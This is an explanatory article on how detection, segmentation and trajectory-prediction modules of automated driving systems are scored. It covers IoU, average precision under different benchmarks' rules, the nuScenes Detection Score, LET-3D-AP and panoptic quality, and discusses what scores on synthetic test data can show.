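# Accuracy metrics for detection, segmentation and trajectory prediction in autonomous driving, and their use on synthetic test data

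## What does it mean to score one module of a driving system, and what counts as synthetic test data?

An automated driving system turns signals from its sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. Many systems do this in stages, with one software module finding the objects around the car, another forecasting where they will move, and another choosing a path between them. Each module has its own input and output, so engineers can test it without running the rest of the system. They give it inputs for which they know the right answer, called the ground truth, and measure how far its output differs from that answer. End-to-end systems, which replace some or all of the stages with a learned network, have fewer outputs that can be tested this way.

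Good ground truth is expensive. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) puts the average price of labelling one image segment by hand at 86 US cents, or about 13 to 26 dollars for an image with 15 to 30 segments. Safety-critical moments are also rare, occurring about once every 30,000 miles according to Californian figures that the survey cites. Both problems have led developers to use synthetic test data, meaning inputs that no sensor recorded in that form on a real road. A computer can generate the fog, the pedestrian or the whole street, and usually the labels as well. It is hard to know how much weight to give a module's score on such inputs.

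### One scene, four modules

Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at dusk, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the kerb.

The object detector receives a camera image, a lidar scan or both, and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class (such as "pedestrian"), a position, a size, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The ground truth is another list of boxes, usually drawn by human annotators. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, van, person or sky, to every pixel of the camera image. Its ground truth is an image of the same size that gives the correct class for each pixel.

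The trajectory predictor takes the pedestrian's positions over the last few seconds, often together with a map, and outputs one or more paths that the pedestrian might follow next. Engineers get the ground truth from later in the recording, which shows where the pedestrian went. That gives only one path, although the pedestrian could just as well have seen the car and stopped.

The planner takes the forecasts and the map and chooses a path and speed for the car itself. Its output has no ground truth in the same sense, because the recording shows what the human driver did, and a driver who braked might also have been able to steer safely around the obstacle.

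Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a system with this structure in *UniSim*, a simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar data. The detector found vehicles in front-camera images and placed them on a bird's-eye view of the road, and a matching step joined the boxes from successive frames into tracks. The predictor used five seconds of track history to produce six possible paths for each vehicle over the next six seconds, and the planner used these paths to work out a manoeuvre. The pedestrian behind the van would be difficult for such a system, since someone who has just come into view has almost no track history for the predictor to use.

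Errors in one module of a driving system carry over to later modules. A module test deliberately prevents this, which makes faults easier to locate. However, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a planner with idealised detections does not show how realistic perception errors would affect it.

### Counting right and wrong boxes

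A detector's box rarely matches the annotator's exactly, so a test needs a rule for what counts as close enough. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For 3D boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area.

Suppose the annotator's box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. If the test requires at least 0.5, the detector's box counts as a true positive. A box that matches no labelled object is a false positive, and a labelled object with no matching box is a miss (a "false negative" in much of the literature). Each labelled object can match only one box, so a duplicate box also counts as a false positive.

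Two ratios summarise the counts:

- precision = true positives / all boxes that the detector reported
- recall = true positives / all labelled objects

Suppose the street contains five labelled people and the detector reports four boxes. Three of the boxes match, including the shifted one, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. If the required IoU rises to 0.7, the shifted box no longer matches. It becomes a false positive and its pedestrian counts as missed, so precision drops to 2/4 and recall to 2/5, even though the detector's output is unchanged.

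The scores also depend on the minimum confidence a box needs to count. Lowering this threshold admits more boxes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, summarizes that trade-off in one number. Segmentation tests apply IoU to sets of pixels. Trajectory prediction tests measure error as the distance in metres between forecast and actual positions.

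### Five kinds of synthetic test data, and where their labels come from

A rendered scene comes from a game engine or a physics-based simulator such as CARLA, a free driving simulator. The program that draws the scene records which object each pixel belongs to, so it can generate the labels automatically. Researchers have also obtained such labels from games whose code they could not read. Song and colleagues describe how Richter and co-workers did this with *Grand Theft Auto V*. Richter's team placed a layer of software between the game and the graphics hardware, recognised objects by the geometry, textures and shaders that passed through it, and labelled about 25,000 frames pixel by pixel.

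Such labels are exact, but they can be unfair to the detector. The program labels a pedestrian even when a van hides them completely, while an annotator working from the image alone would draw no box. Unless the tester excludes hidden objects, failing to detect them counts as a miss. Song and colleagues give a person behind a truck as an example of this labelling problem, and they ran a label-checking tool over Virtual KITTI, a rendered imitation of the real KITTI driving recordings, to show how one might find bad annotations.

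An edited recording is real sensor data with something added by computer. Foggy Cityscapes, for instance, adds artificial fog to real street images and keeps the labels from the original, clear images. The labels therefore still mark a pedestrian's position correctly, even where the fog hides the pedestrian completely.

To make a reconstructed scene, researchers fit a 3D model to a real recording and render it again, possibly from a new viewpoint. The two dominant methods are neural radiance fields, in which a network returns the colour and opacity of any point in space, and Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small translucent blobs. Yang and colleagues used PandaSet, a public collection of 103 eight-second drives in San Francisco, and modelled the fixed background and the moving road users separately. They could then delete a car, move it, or shift the camera two or three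 metres to the side. The labels are the recorded boxes, which move with whatever the editor moves, so they still contain the annotators' mistakes. Even hand-made tracks could be inaccurate enough to blur the rendered vehicles, so the researchers let the model adjust the tracks during fitting.

To make generated video, a tester first supplies the labels as a layout, typically of boxes and lanes, and a generative model then produces images to fit it. The images may not match the layout, so a box labelled "pedestrian" may not contain a pedestrian. Song and colleagues note that early image generators gave little fine control and sometimes deformed objects, which made automatic annotation less practical.

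Simulated traffic consists of road users' movements, and a predictor can run on it without images. Rules, an optimiser or a learned model decide where each road user goes, and the predictor's ground truth is whatever that road user does next. Simulated traffic is often combined with another kind of synthetic data. For example, Yang and colleagues demonstrated new scenarios on their reconstructed streets, with the paths of the other road users specified by hand. A predictor could do badly on such paths because it had learned how real people move.

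### What a synthetic score can be evidence for

Synthetic data are also used to train modules, but success in training is weak evidence that the data are suitable for testing. Even unrealistic images can help with training. In domain randomisation, which Song and colleagues review, developers randomly alter the simulated environment so that the network learns an object's essential features and ignores the rest. A detector trained this way may work well on real roads, but a tester could learn little about that performance from its score on more such images.

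Yang and colleagues tested the two uses separately. They trained a detector on real drives and tested it on 24 simulated ones, and they trained detectors on 79 simulated drives and tested them on real ones. The results can differ a good deal. On images from Instant-NGP, a rival reconstruction method, the real-trained detector's mean average precision fell from 40.9 to 22.6, yet a detector trained on such images reached 34.0 on real data.

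Even when synthetic data are used only for testing, people use the score to claim that model A beats model B, that the module has a certain accuracy on real roads, or that the synthetic data are realistic. These claims need different evidence. If detectors A and B score 45 and 38 on rendered streets and 60 and 50 on real ones, the rendered test correctly ranks A above B but understates A's accuracy by 15 points. Ranking models requires that the rendering preserve their order, while estimating real accuracy also requires knowing how much the rendering lowers scores and whether that drop is the same for other models and streets.

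To test a claim that synthetic data are realistic, researchers use the module to measure the data. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023), a study of simulated lidar, holds that a system should perform in simulation exactly as it would in the real world for the same scenario. In line with this standard, Yang and colleagues ran their detector on each real image and on its simulated twin, and used the detections on the real image as the labels. The resulting score, called detection agreement, can therefore be high even for a poor detector, such as one that reports the same nonexistent car in both images.

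Published comparisons of real and synthetic data do not always address the claim a reader wants to make. Virtual KITTI ran tracking algorithms on real sequences and on rendered clones of them and found a limited difference, which is evidence about accuracy, at least for those algorithms and streets. SHIFT, also a rendered dataset, compared how performance changed with conditions in its own data and in the real recordings of BDD100K. A matching trend helps show whether night is harder than day, but it does not establish the real score at night or show that two competing detectors would rank in the same order on real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole systems, where finding failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail and estimating operational risk each require their own evidence.

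### False confidence and false alarm

A synthetic test can mislead in two directions, for which Lambertenghi and colleagues use the names false confidence and false alarm. False confidence arises when the simulation is kinder than reality and fails to expose a fault. If the renderer draws the pedestrian with a crisp outline against the van, the detector may succeed in every run and still miss a real person in a dark coat at dusk. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulation. The reconstruction method of Yang and colleagues blurs objects whose shape changes as they move, because it does not model that motion. A walking pedestrian is such an object, and a detector that misses the blur might have found the person. (A false alarm in this sense is a wrong test result. It should not be confused with a false positive, a box without an object.)

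The content of a synthetic scene can make a test score misleading as easily as its appearance can. Song and colleagues observe that Virtual KITTI contains vehicles but no pedestrians, cyclists or night driving. A module could therefore score perfectly on it without being tested on any of these.

False confidence is the more serious error because it can let a dangerous fault onto the road, whereas false alarms send engineers after defects of the simulator. A stricter pass mark reduces false confidence but tends to increase false alarms, which is why Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to report how often each occurs. An average score doesn't show this. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in matched real and synthetic images, and the detector finds 80 in each set. Recall is 80% in both, but the detector may have missed ten people only in the real images and ten others only in the synthetic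 ones. That would be ten cases of false confidence and ten false alarms. These errors cancel in the average, but they still matter to someone looking for faults to repair.

### How common the practice is

The broadest survey is by Lambertenghi and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026. They kept 235 of 4,195 publications, all peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests of driving systems. The most common kind of measurement, used in 107 studies, compares sensor or perception results. Average precision or its mean over classes appears in 27 studies, and IoU or another measure of segmentation overlap in 20. CARLA is the most common simulator, used in 45 studies.

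These figures probably understate how often people score modules on synthetic data, because the search left out industrial reports and the selection excluded work that did not address the difference between simulation and reality. For example, a paper that reports a detector's average precision on rendered streets without relating it to real streets would not qualify. Only 61 of the 235 studies report measurements from more than one of four categories: sensor and perception results, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Most therefore offer no way to connect a detector's score with what the car then did.

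There is little evidence on trajectory predictors. Fifteen studies report a trajectory error, but the mapping lists only two that test a trajectory predictor. The calculation that scores a forecast also measures how far any driven or simulated path lies from a reference path, and most of the fifteen seem to use it that way. Judging by their titles, five concern models of traffic or driver behaviour, five concern vehicles, planners or driving functions, and three concern an end-to-end driver, a model of vehicle dynamics and a localisation method.

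To judge simulated sensor data, the two sensor simulation studies by Yang and colleagues and Manivasagam and colleagues ran a full system that included a predictor. The prediction error in *UniSim* is the distance between forecasts made from simulated images and the most likely forecast made from the real ones. The calculation does not use the paths the other vehicles actually took.

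## How is average precision computed, and why do benchmarks compute it differently?

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all confidence thresholds in one number. Each major benchmark has its own rules for computing it, and the ranking of detectors can change with the rules, though papers often report AP as if there were only one way to compute it. An AP of 45 on rendered street scenes means little without knowing which benchmark's rules were used.

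### From a list of boxes to one number

The tester computes average precision for one class of object at a time, such as cars. The tester pools the detector's car boxes from all the test images, sorts them from highest to lowest confidence, and works down the list. A box counts as a true positive if it matches a labelled car in the same image that no earlier box has matched. The matching is greedy, so a box stays matched to its car even if a less confident box fits that car better.

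Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector reports five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are a hit, a false positive, two hits and another false positive.

| Rank | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | false | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | hit | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
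| 5 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each row gives the precision and recall that the tester would measure with the threshold just below that box's confidence. Together the rows trace the precision-recall curve, which is usually jagged. Here precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 0.75. Interpolation removes the dips by assigning to each recall level r the best precision available at that recall or any higher one:

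p_interp(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

The justification is that nobody would choose to stop at the third box, with a precision of 0.67, when going on to the fourth improves precision and recall together. In the example the interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is 0, because the detector never finds the fourth car at any threshold. AP is the area under this staircase:

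AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs of all the classes. Each class has equal weight, so forty bicycles can affect the score as much as ten thousand cars.

Now suppose the fourth box sits slightly to one side of its car, and a stricter matching rule counts it as a false positive. Only the first and third boxes are still hits, so AP falls by a third, to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.417.

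AP also depends on the order of the boxes. The original five boxes would give an AP of 0.75 with both false positives ranked last, and 0.45 with both ranked first. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli et al., 2019) shows how large this effect can be on real data. Its detector, MonoDIS, estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. On the cars that KITTI classes as easy, MonoDIS reached an AP of 18.05 when it ranked its boxes by its confidence in their 3D shape and position, but only 2.70 when the researchers replaced those confidences with random numbers.

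### Eleven recall levels or forty

PASCAL VOC, an image recognition contest that set the pattern for later benchmarks, counted a box as a match at an IoU of 0.5. From 2007 to 2010, its organisers approximated the area under the curve by averaging the interpolated precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1). In the example, three of those levels have a precision of 1, five have 0.75 and three have 0, which gives (3 + 3.75) / 11 = 0.614 instead of 0.625.

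A difference as small as 0.011 mattered on hard tasks, as Simonelli and colleagues found when they examined KITTI, whose organisers had adopted the eleven-point rule. The lowest of the eleven levels is a recall of zero, and a single correct box is enough to earn full precision there. A program that correctly reported just one car in the whole test set would therefore score 1/11, or 9.09%. That is higher than the scores of two published detectors, OFTNet and FQNet, which had achieved 3.28% and 3.48% for 3D boxes around cars in the easy category.

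The remedy was to average over forty recall levels, from 1/40 to 1, leaving out zero. (In the worked example this gives 0.625 again.) Rescoring the KITTI test results this way moved the best version of MonoDIS ahead of another detector, ROI-10D, on easy cars. ROI-10D had led by 12.30 to 11.81 under the old rule, but trailed by 4.32 to 10.37 under the new one. The KITTI organisers switched to forty levels on 8 October 2019, according to their rules page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. KITTI scores from before that date are not comparable with later ones.

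### Overlap or distance

IoU depends on the size of the object as well as the size of the error. Suppose a detector predicts a car's box correctly except that it is 0.3 m too far forward. Seen from above, the car measures 4.5 by 2 m, so the predicted and true boxes share 4.2 × 2 = 8.4 m² and together cover 9 + 9 − 8.4 = 9.6 m², which gives an IoU of 0.875. For a pedestrian whose box measures 0.6 by 0.6 m, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.18 m² out of 0.54 m², an IoU of 0.33.

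KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If these thresholds are applied to the view from above, a car's box with a 0.3 m forward error passes easily, but a pedestrian's box with the same error fails despite the lower threshold. The car's box could shift forward by nearly 0.8 m and still count as a correct detection, while the pedestrian's could shift by only 0.2 m. An error of 0.3 m is modest in either case for a planner deciding whether someone is about to step into the road.

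Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) used a different matching rule for *nuScenes*, their dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A predicted box matches an object if their centres are within a set distance of each other on the ground, regardless of box size. The researchers compute AP at four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and average the results. When they scored published detectors with both rules, the camera-based detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles under KITTI's IoU thresholds, so they could not be ranked. With a 2 m limit between centres, MonoDIS was clearly the best of them, and on bicycles it also beat two detectors that used lidar.

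Distance matching can accept boxes with large errors. At the 4 m limit, a box centred 3.5 m from a pedestrian counts as a hit, though it may place a person who is in the road on the pavement. A box with the wrong length or heading also counts if its centre is within the limit.

Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection*, noticed that different kinds of camera-based detector dominated KITTI and nuScenes, and that the most popular methods on nuScenes did not report KITTI results. They scored representative detectors on KITTI data with nuScenes-style metrics and on nuScenes data with KITTI-style metrics, and found that the metric was the main cause of this difference between the benchmarks.

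### The nuScenes Detection Score

Because centre distance leaves out so much about a box, Caesar and colleagues measure the rest separately. For every box within 2 m of its object they compute five errors:

- position: the distance between the two centres, in metres
- size: 1 minus the IoU after lining up the two boxes' centres and headings
- orientation: the difference in heading, in radians
- velocity: the difference in velocity, in metres per second
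- attributes: the share of wrong answers to questions such as whether a person is sitting or standing

They average each error over the classes, leaving out the cases where it makes no sense, such as the velocity of a traffic cone. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) then combines the five averages with mAP:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over the five errors, so half of the score comes from finding objects and half from describing them. Two detectors from the original paper, the lidar-based PointPillars and the camera-based MonoDIS, illustrate the effect.

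| Detector | mAP | Position (m) | Size | Orientation (rad) | Velocity (m/s) | Attributes | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0.305 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.453 |
| MonoDIS | 0.304 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.13 | 0.384 |

PointPillars and MonoDIS have about the same mAP, but PointPillars scores almost seven points higher on NDS. The difference in velocity error accounts for 6.8 of those points. PointPillars also placed its boxes more accurately, but MonoDIS made up for that by predicting attributes better. The formula caps each error at 1, so MonoDIS would have had the same NDS if its velocity error had been 15 m/s instead of 1.55. The formula also sets the relative weight of unlike quantities. Below the cap, cutting the average velocity error by 0.1 m/s raises NDS by the same amount as adding two points of mAP.

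PointPillars and MonoDIS have equal mAPs but perform very differently on individual classes. PointPillars scored 68.4 on cars and 1.1 on bicycles, which return few lidar points, while MonoDIS scored 47.8 on cars and 24.5 on bicycles. If bicycles were unusually easy to see in a test set, as they might be on a rendered street, either detector could score well above the other.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the nuScenes team's review of the dataset's first years, defends NDS because it is a plain weighted sum, so the contribution of each class and each error is visible. The paper contrasts this with KITTI, where every class and difficulty level has its own table and most papers compare only cars of medium difficulty. The breakdown of NDS helps only if people publish the component scores. A fall in NDS on synthetic images could come from missed pedestrians or from poor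 velocity estimates, and the total does not distinguish them.

### Which objects count

A benchmark's organisers also decide which objects a detector has to find, and this can affect the score as much as the matching rule does.

KITTI classes objects as easy, moderate or hard by how they appear in the image. An easy object is at least 40 pixels high and unoccluded, with no more than 15% of it outside the frame. A moderate object is at least 25 pixels high and may be partly occluded and up to 30% outside the frame. A hard object may be difficult to see and up to half outside the frame. People could not recognise the objects in about 2% of the hard boxes, so KITTI gives the hard results only for reference and ranks detectors on the moderate ones.

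nuScenes sets its limits by distance, which the software library d3d lists as 50 m for vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and 30 m for cones and barriers. Objects that returned no lidar or radar signal do not count, a rule that *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows. Caesar and colleagues also discard the part of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because it is noisy, and rescale the rest. *Diffusion-Based Particle-DETR for BEV Perception* (2023) describes the area as being computed in practice as an average over 100 recall levels.

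The Waymo Open Dataset comes from the company of that name, which runs driverless taxis. Its rules page, Waymo's *3D Detection*, sorts objects by the number of lidar points on them. Those with more than five points are normally LEVEL_1 and those with one to five are LEVEL_2, though annotators can also mark an object as LEVEL_2 by hand. The official ranking covers both levels and leaves out objects with no points at all. It also takes account of heading. A box that faces the right way counts as a full hit, one that is 90 degrees off counts as half, and one that faces backwards counts as nothing. (The formula on the page gives the heading error itself as the weight, which would reward backwards boxes. To weight by heading accuracy, as the page intends, one has to subtract it from 1.)

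The other two commonly used benchmarks are COCO and Argoverse 2. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with no rules specific to driving, but its version of AP is used to score many 2D detectors for cars. It averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. A pedestrian box with an IoU of 0.6 would pass the three lowest thresholds and fail the other seven. Argoverse 2, a driving dataset from several American cities, uses the same four centre distances as nuScenes but evaluates objects up to 150 m away. Its ranking score multiplies AP by a factor that shrinks as errors in position, size and heading grow.

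| Benchmark | A box matches if | Objects that count | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | IoU is at least 0.5 | all except those marked difficult | mAP |
| COCO | IoU passes each of ten thresholds, 0.5 to 0.95 | all, with separate scores by size | mAP over classes and thresholds |
| KITTI | IoU is at least 0.7 (cars) or 0.5 (pedestrians, cyclists) | by height in pixels, occlusion and truncation | AP per class, moderate difficulty |
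| nuScenes | centres lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m | up to 30, 40 or 50 m, with a lidar or radar return | NDS |
| Waymo | IoU is at least 0.7 (vehicles) or 0.5 (pedestrians, cyclists) | at least one lidar point | heading-weighted mAP, both levels |
| Argoverse 2 | centres lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m | up to 150 m | AP scaled down by box errors |

These filters are hard to apply to synthetic test data. If a simulator labels every pedestrian, hidden or not, the tester has to invent a substitute for the lidar-point rule. Generated video has no lidar scan of its own in which to count points. Even on real data, the rule favors some sensors over others. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that some nuScenes objects appear in the lidar or radar data but not in any camera image, so a camera-only detector is penalized for missing objects it could not see.

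Researchers who work with synthetic data often use a simpler evaluation. Özeren and Bhowmick (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks*, trained detectors on mixtures of real and synthetic frames and tested them on KITTI and other real recordings. They reported mAP for cars and pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That is reasonable for comparing their own models, but KITTI uses a threshold of 0.7 for cars, so their KITTI scores are not comparable with the official ones.

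### Allowing for poor depth estimates

A camera shows an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. A camera-only detector may therefore find a car and get its size and heading right, but place it two metres too far away. At a strict IoU threshold, this counts as both a false positive and a miss. Waymo's proposed *LET-3D-AP* (2022), where LET stands for "longitudinal error tolerant", treats such errors separately.

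The method splits the position error into a part along the line of sight from the camera and a part across it. Only the part along the line of sight gets a tolerance, which grows with distance. At a setting of 10%, a car 50 m away has a tolerance of 5 m, and a fixed minimum applies to nearby objects. The tester then computes

affinity = 1 − min(error along the line of sight / tolerance, 1)

If the affinity is above zero, the tester slides the predicted box along the sensor's line of sight to the point nearest the true centre, then calculates the IoU. Errors in size, heading and sideways position still lower the IoU.

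If the car at 50 m points straight away from the camera and its predicted box is perfect except for being 2 m too far away, the IoU without the correction is 2.5/6.5 = 0.38, a failure. With the correction, the IoU is 1 and the affinity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The paper defines two scores. LET-3D-AP counts the box as a full hit, while LET-3D-APL counts it as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false positive when computing precision, so depth errors still lower the score. Waymo used LET-3D-APL to pick the winners of its camera-only contest in 2022.

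The tolerance can reverse rankings. On vehicles in Waymo's test set, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, the camera-only detector BEVFormer had an ordinary 3D AP of 50.7, against 78.6 for the lidar-based PointPillars. With LET-3D-AP's 10% tolerance, BEVFormer led by 82.9 to 80.7. The paper concludes that camera detectors can already surpass lidar detectors by this measure, but PointPillars still led by 76.7 to 68.8 on LET-3D-APL at the same tolerance, and by 66.2 to 50.1 on LET-3D-AP beyond 50 m. PointPillars was also an old baseline by then. SWFormer, a newer lidar detector in the same comparison, scored 89.7 on LET-3D-AP.

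Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the same problem with centre distances. For objects 50 to 80 m away, a camera-based detector scored badly under nuScenes' four fixed distance limits, although its boxes looked better than those of a lidar-based detector when drawn on the images. The researchers proposed limits that widen with distance. Whether a 5 m error at 50 m is acceptable depends on how the rest of the car uses the box. No detection metric can determine that, so *LET-3D-AP* lets the user set the tolerance.

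### What AP leaves out

AP summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, but a car on the road uses only one threshold, or perhaps one for each class. Two detectors with the same AP can therefore make very different errors on the road. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians with no false positives, and never finds the rest at any threshold, has an AP of 0.6. So does a detector that finds every pedestrian but has a precision of 0.6 at every level of recall. The first could lead the car to hit a pedestrian it missed, while the second could make it brake for people who are not there. Distinguishing them requires the precision and recall at the threshold the car will use, and that precision depends on how crowded the test scenes are.

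AP also gives every object of a class the same weight, so a child eight metres ahead counts as much as a man on the far pavement at 38 m. Breaking the results down by distance helps a little, and Waymo's rules provide for this, with bands that end at 35 and 50 m. In the *LET-3D-AP* tests, SWFormer's ordinary AP for vehicles was 96.0 within 30 m and 78.7 beyond 50 m. The overall score therefore depends on how many of the objects are far away, and a synthetic test set with more distant traffic than the real one would lower it even if the images were flawless. Distance is only a rough guide to danger, and since 2020 nuScenes has also had a measure that compares how a planner behaves when given the detected boxes with how it behaves when given the true ones.

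AP can also be the same whether a detector's misses are isolated or consecutive. Annotators label nuScenes at two frames per second. Suppose a detector misses ten of the hundred pedestrian boxes in a set of scenes. If the misses fall on ten different people, each person goes undetected for about half a second, and a tracker can usually bridge the gap. If the detector misses the same person ten times in a row, that person goes undetected for five seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 50 m.

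Caesar and colleagues devised two measures for their tracking benchmark: the time from an object's first appearance to its first detection, and the longest gap in its track. MonoDIS, a camera-based detector, did best of the three detectors they compared on the second measure, although it also broke its tracks into the most pieces and had a much lower AP than the leading lidar method. The researchers suggest that camera-based detectors may be less likely to lose an object for a long time.

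Finally, AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes. Halving every confidence leaves AP unchanged, but a planner that ignores boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or less would then discard every box. AP also doesn't measure whether a detector is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence near 0.8 are correct. This is important for synthetic tests. A detector might give real pedestrians confidences around 0.7 and rendered ones around 0.4, while the confidences of its false positives fall enough to keep the ranking the same. Its AP would be equal on the two sets, but its recall at a threshold of 0.5 would be far lower on the rendered one.

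### Where the leading scores stand

Scores on KITTI's oldest leaderboard, for 2D boxes in camera images, are close to the maximum. In June 2026 the best score for cars of moderate difficulty was 98.06%, by ViKIENet, and the detector in hundredth place had 94.75%. These scores don't show that car detection is solved, because the KITTI organisers score 2D boxes, 3D boxes and boxes seen from above separately, and a detector can do well on the first while failing on the others. In tests by Simonelli and colleagues, the best version of MonoDIS scored 89.15 on moderate cars with 2D boxes and 7.94 with 3D boxes, on the same images.

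Scores on nuScenes are lower and cover more. The winner of the first contest, in 2019, had an NDS of 0.633. In December 2025, Fong and colleagues cited 0.746 for SparseLIF, which combines cameras and lidar, and noted that progress had slowed.

They also compared detectors' mAP on two sets of real recordings from the same project, which gives a baseline for judging differences between real and synthetic scores. For 32 detectors, they looked up the mAP on a dataset's validation set, which developers use while building a detector, and on its test set, whose labels are secret. The median difference was 1.6% on nuScenes, 3.6% on KITTI and 3.8% on Waymo. The correlation between validation and test results was 99.7% on nuScenes but only 82.4% on KITTI. Some of this probably reflects tuning to the validation set, and the three benchmarks' metrics are not strictly comparable. Even so, a three-point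 drop from real to synthetic images is no larger than the drops commonly seen between two sets of real images.

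## How is overlap measured for segmentation, road maps and 3D occupancy?

Average precision requires a list of boxes with confidences, but a segmentation network only gives each pixel a class. Testers therefore compare regions by applying intersection over union (IoU) to sets of pixels. They use the same calculation for road maps seen from above and for 3D grids of occupied space.

### From a confusion matrix to mIoU

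The tester first fills in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many pixels of each true class the network assigned to each predicted class. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel image, and the network labels 500 of the pedestrian's pixels as road and all other pixels correctly.

| True class | Predicted road | Predicted person | Predicted other |
|---|---|---|---|
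| Road | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 599,000 |

The true positives (TP) of a class lie on the diagonal. The rest of its row holds its false negatives (FN), and the rest of its column holds its false positives (FP). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the person class this gives 500 / (500 + 0 + 500) = 0.5. The same 500 pixels are false positives for road, but road is so large that its IoU falls only to 0.999. The mean over the three classes, the mIoU, is 0.83.

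Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels assigned the right class, is 99.95%. Missing half of the pedestrian's pixels lowers pixel accuracy by 0.05 points but halves the IoU of the pedestrian class. With the 19 classes of a typical street benchmark, it would lower mIoU by 2.6 points.

PASCAL VOC's first segmentation contest, in 2007, measured the share of each class's labelled pixels that the network got right. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) note in *Boundary IoU* that this measure favours predictions that are too large. For example, a network that labelled the whole image "person" would get every person pixel right. PASCAL VOC later adopted IoU, which penalises the surplus pixels as false positives.

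### Large objects hide small ones

Averaging IoU over classes gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but large objects still count more than small ones within a class. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German, is a standard benchmark for segmentation. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over the whole test set before computing the IoU for each class. Suppose the set contains two pedestrians, one near the camera who covers 9,000 pixels and one farther away who covers 1,000. If the network segments the near one perfectly and misses the other, the pooled IoU is 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.9, whereas the average of the two pedestrians' IoUs is 0.5.

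Like AP, the pooled score therefore also depends on how many of the test set's pedestrians are far away.

Cordts and colleagues therefore added an instance-weighted score for people and vehicles:

iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN)

iTP and iFN are weighted counts of true positive and false negative pixels. Each pixel's weight is the average size of objects in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. In the example, the average is 5,000 pixels, so each pixel of the near pedestrian has a weight of 5/9 and each pixel of the far one has a weight of 5. iTP and iFN are then 5,000 each, and the iIoU is 0.5. False positive pixels are counted without weighting because they belong to no labelled object.

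To test how the two scores respond to lost detail, the researchers shrank the correct label images, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a network had produced it. Shrinking by a factor of 8 gave an IoU of 90.7 but an iIoU of 82.8. At a factor of 64, where small objects have largely disappeared, the scores were 63.8 and 35.1. The best network of the time had an IoU of 67.1, only slightly better than labels with almost all their fine detail removed.

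### Counting objects as well as pixels

Neither score drops when a network merges two people standing side by side, because both use only class labels. Panoptic segmentation requires the network to separate them. Each pixel gets a class and, for countable things such as cars and people, an object number. Each uncountable "stuff" class, such as road or sky, forms one segment per image.

Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, match a predicted segment to a labelled one of the same class if their IoU is above 0.5. Such a prediction covers more than half of the labelled segment. Predicted segments cannot overlap, so no two of them can match the same object, and the tester needs no ranking by confidence. For each class, panoptic quality (PQ) is then

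PQ = (sum of the matched IoUs) / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

where TP, FP and FN now count segments. PQ is also the product of two numbers: segmentation quality, which is the average IoU of the matches, and recognition quality, TP / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN). Suppose a street has three pedestrians. The network matches two of them, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, misses one and invents one. Its segmentation quality is 0.7, its recognition quality is 2/3, and its PQ is 0.47.

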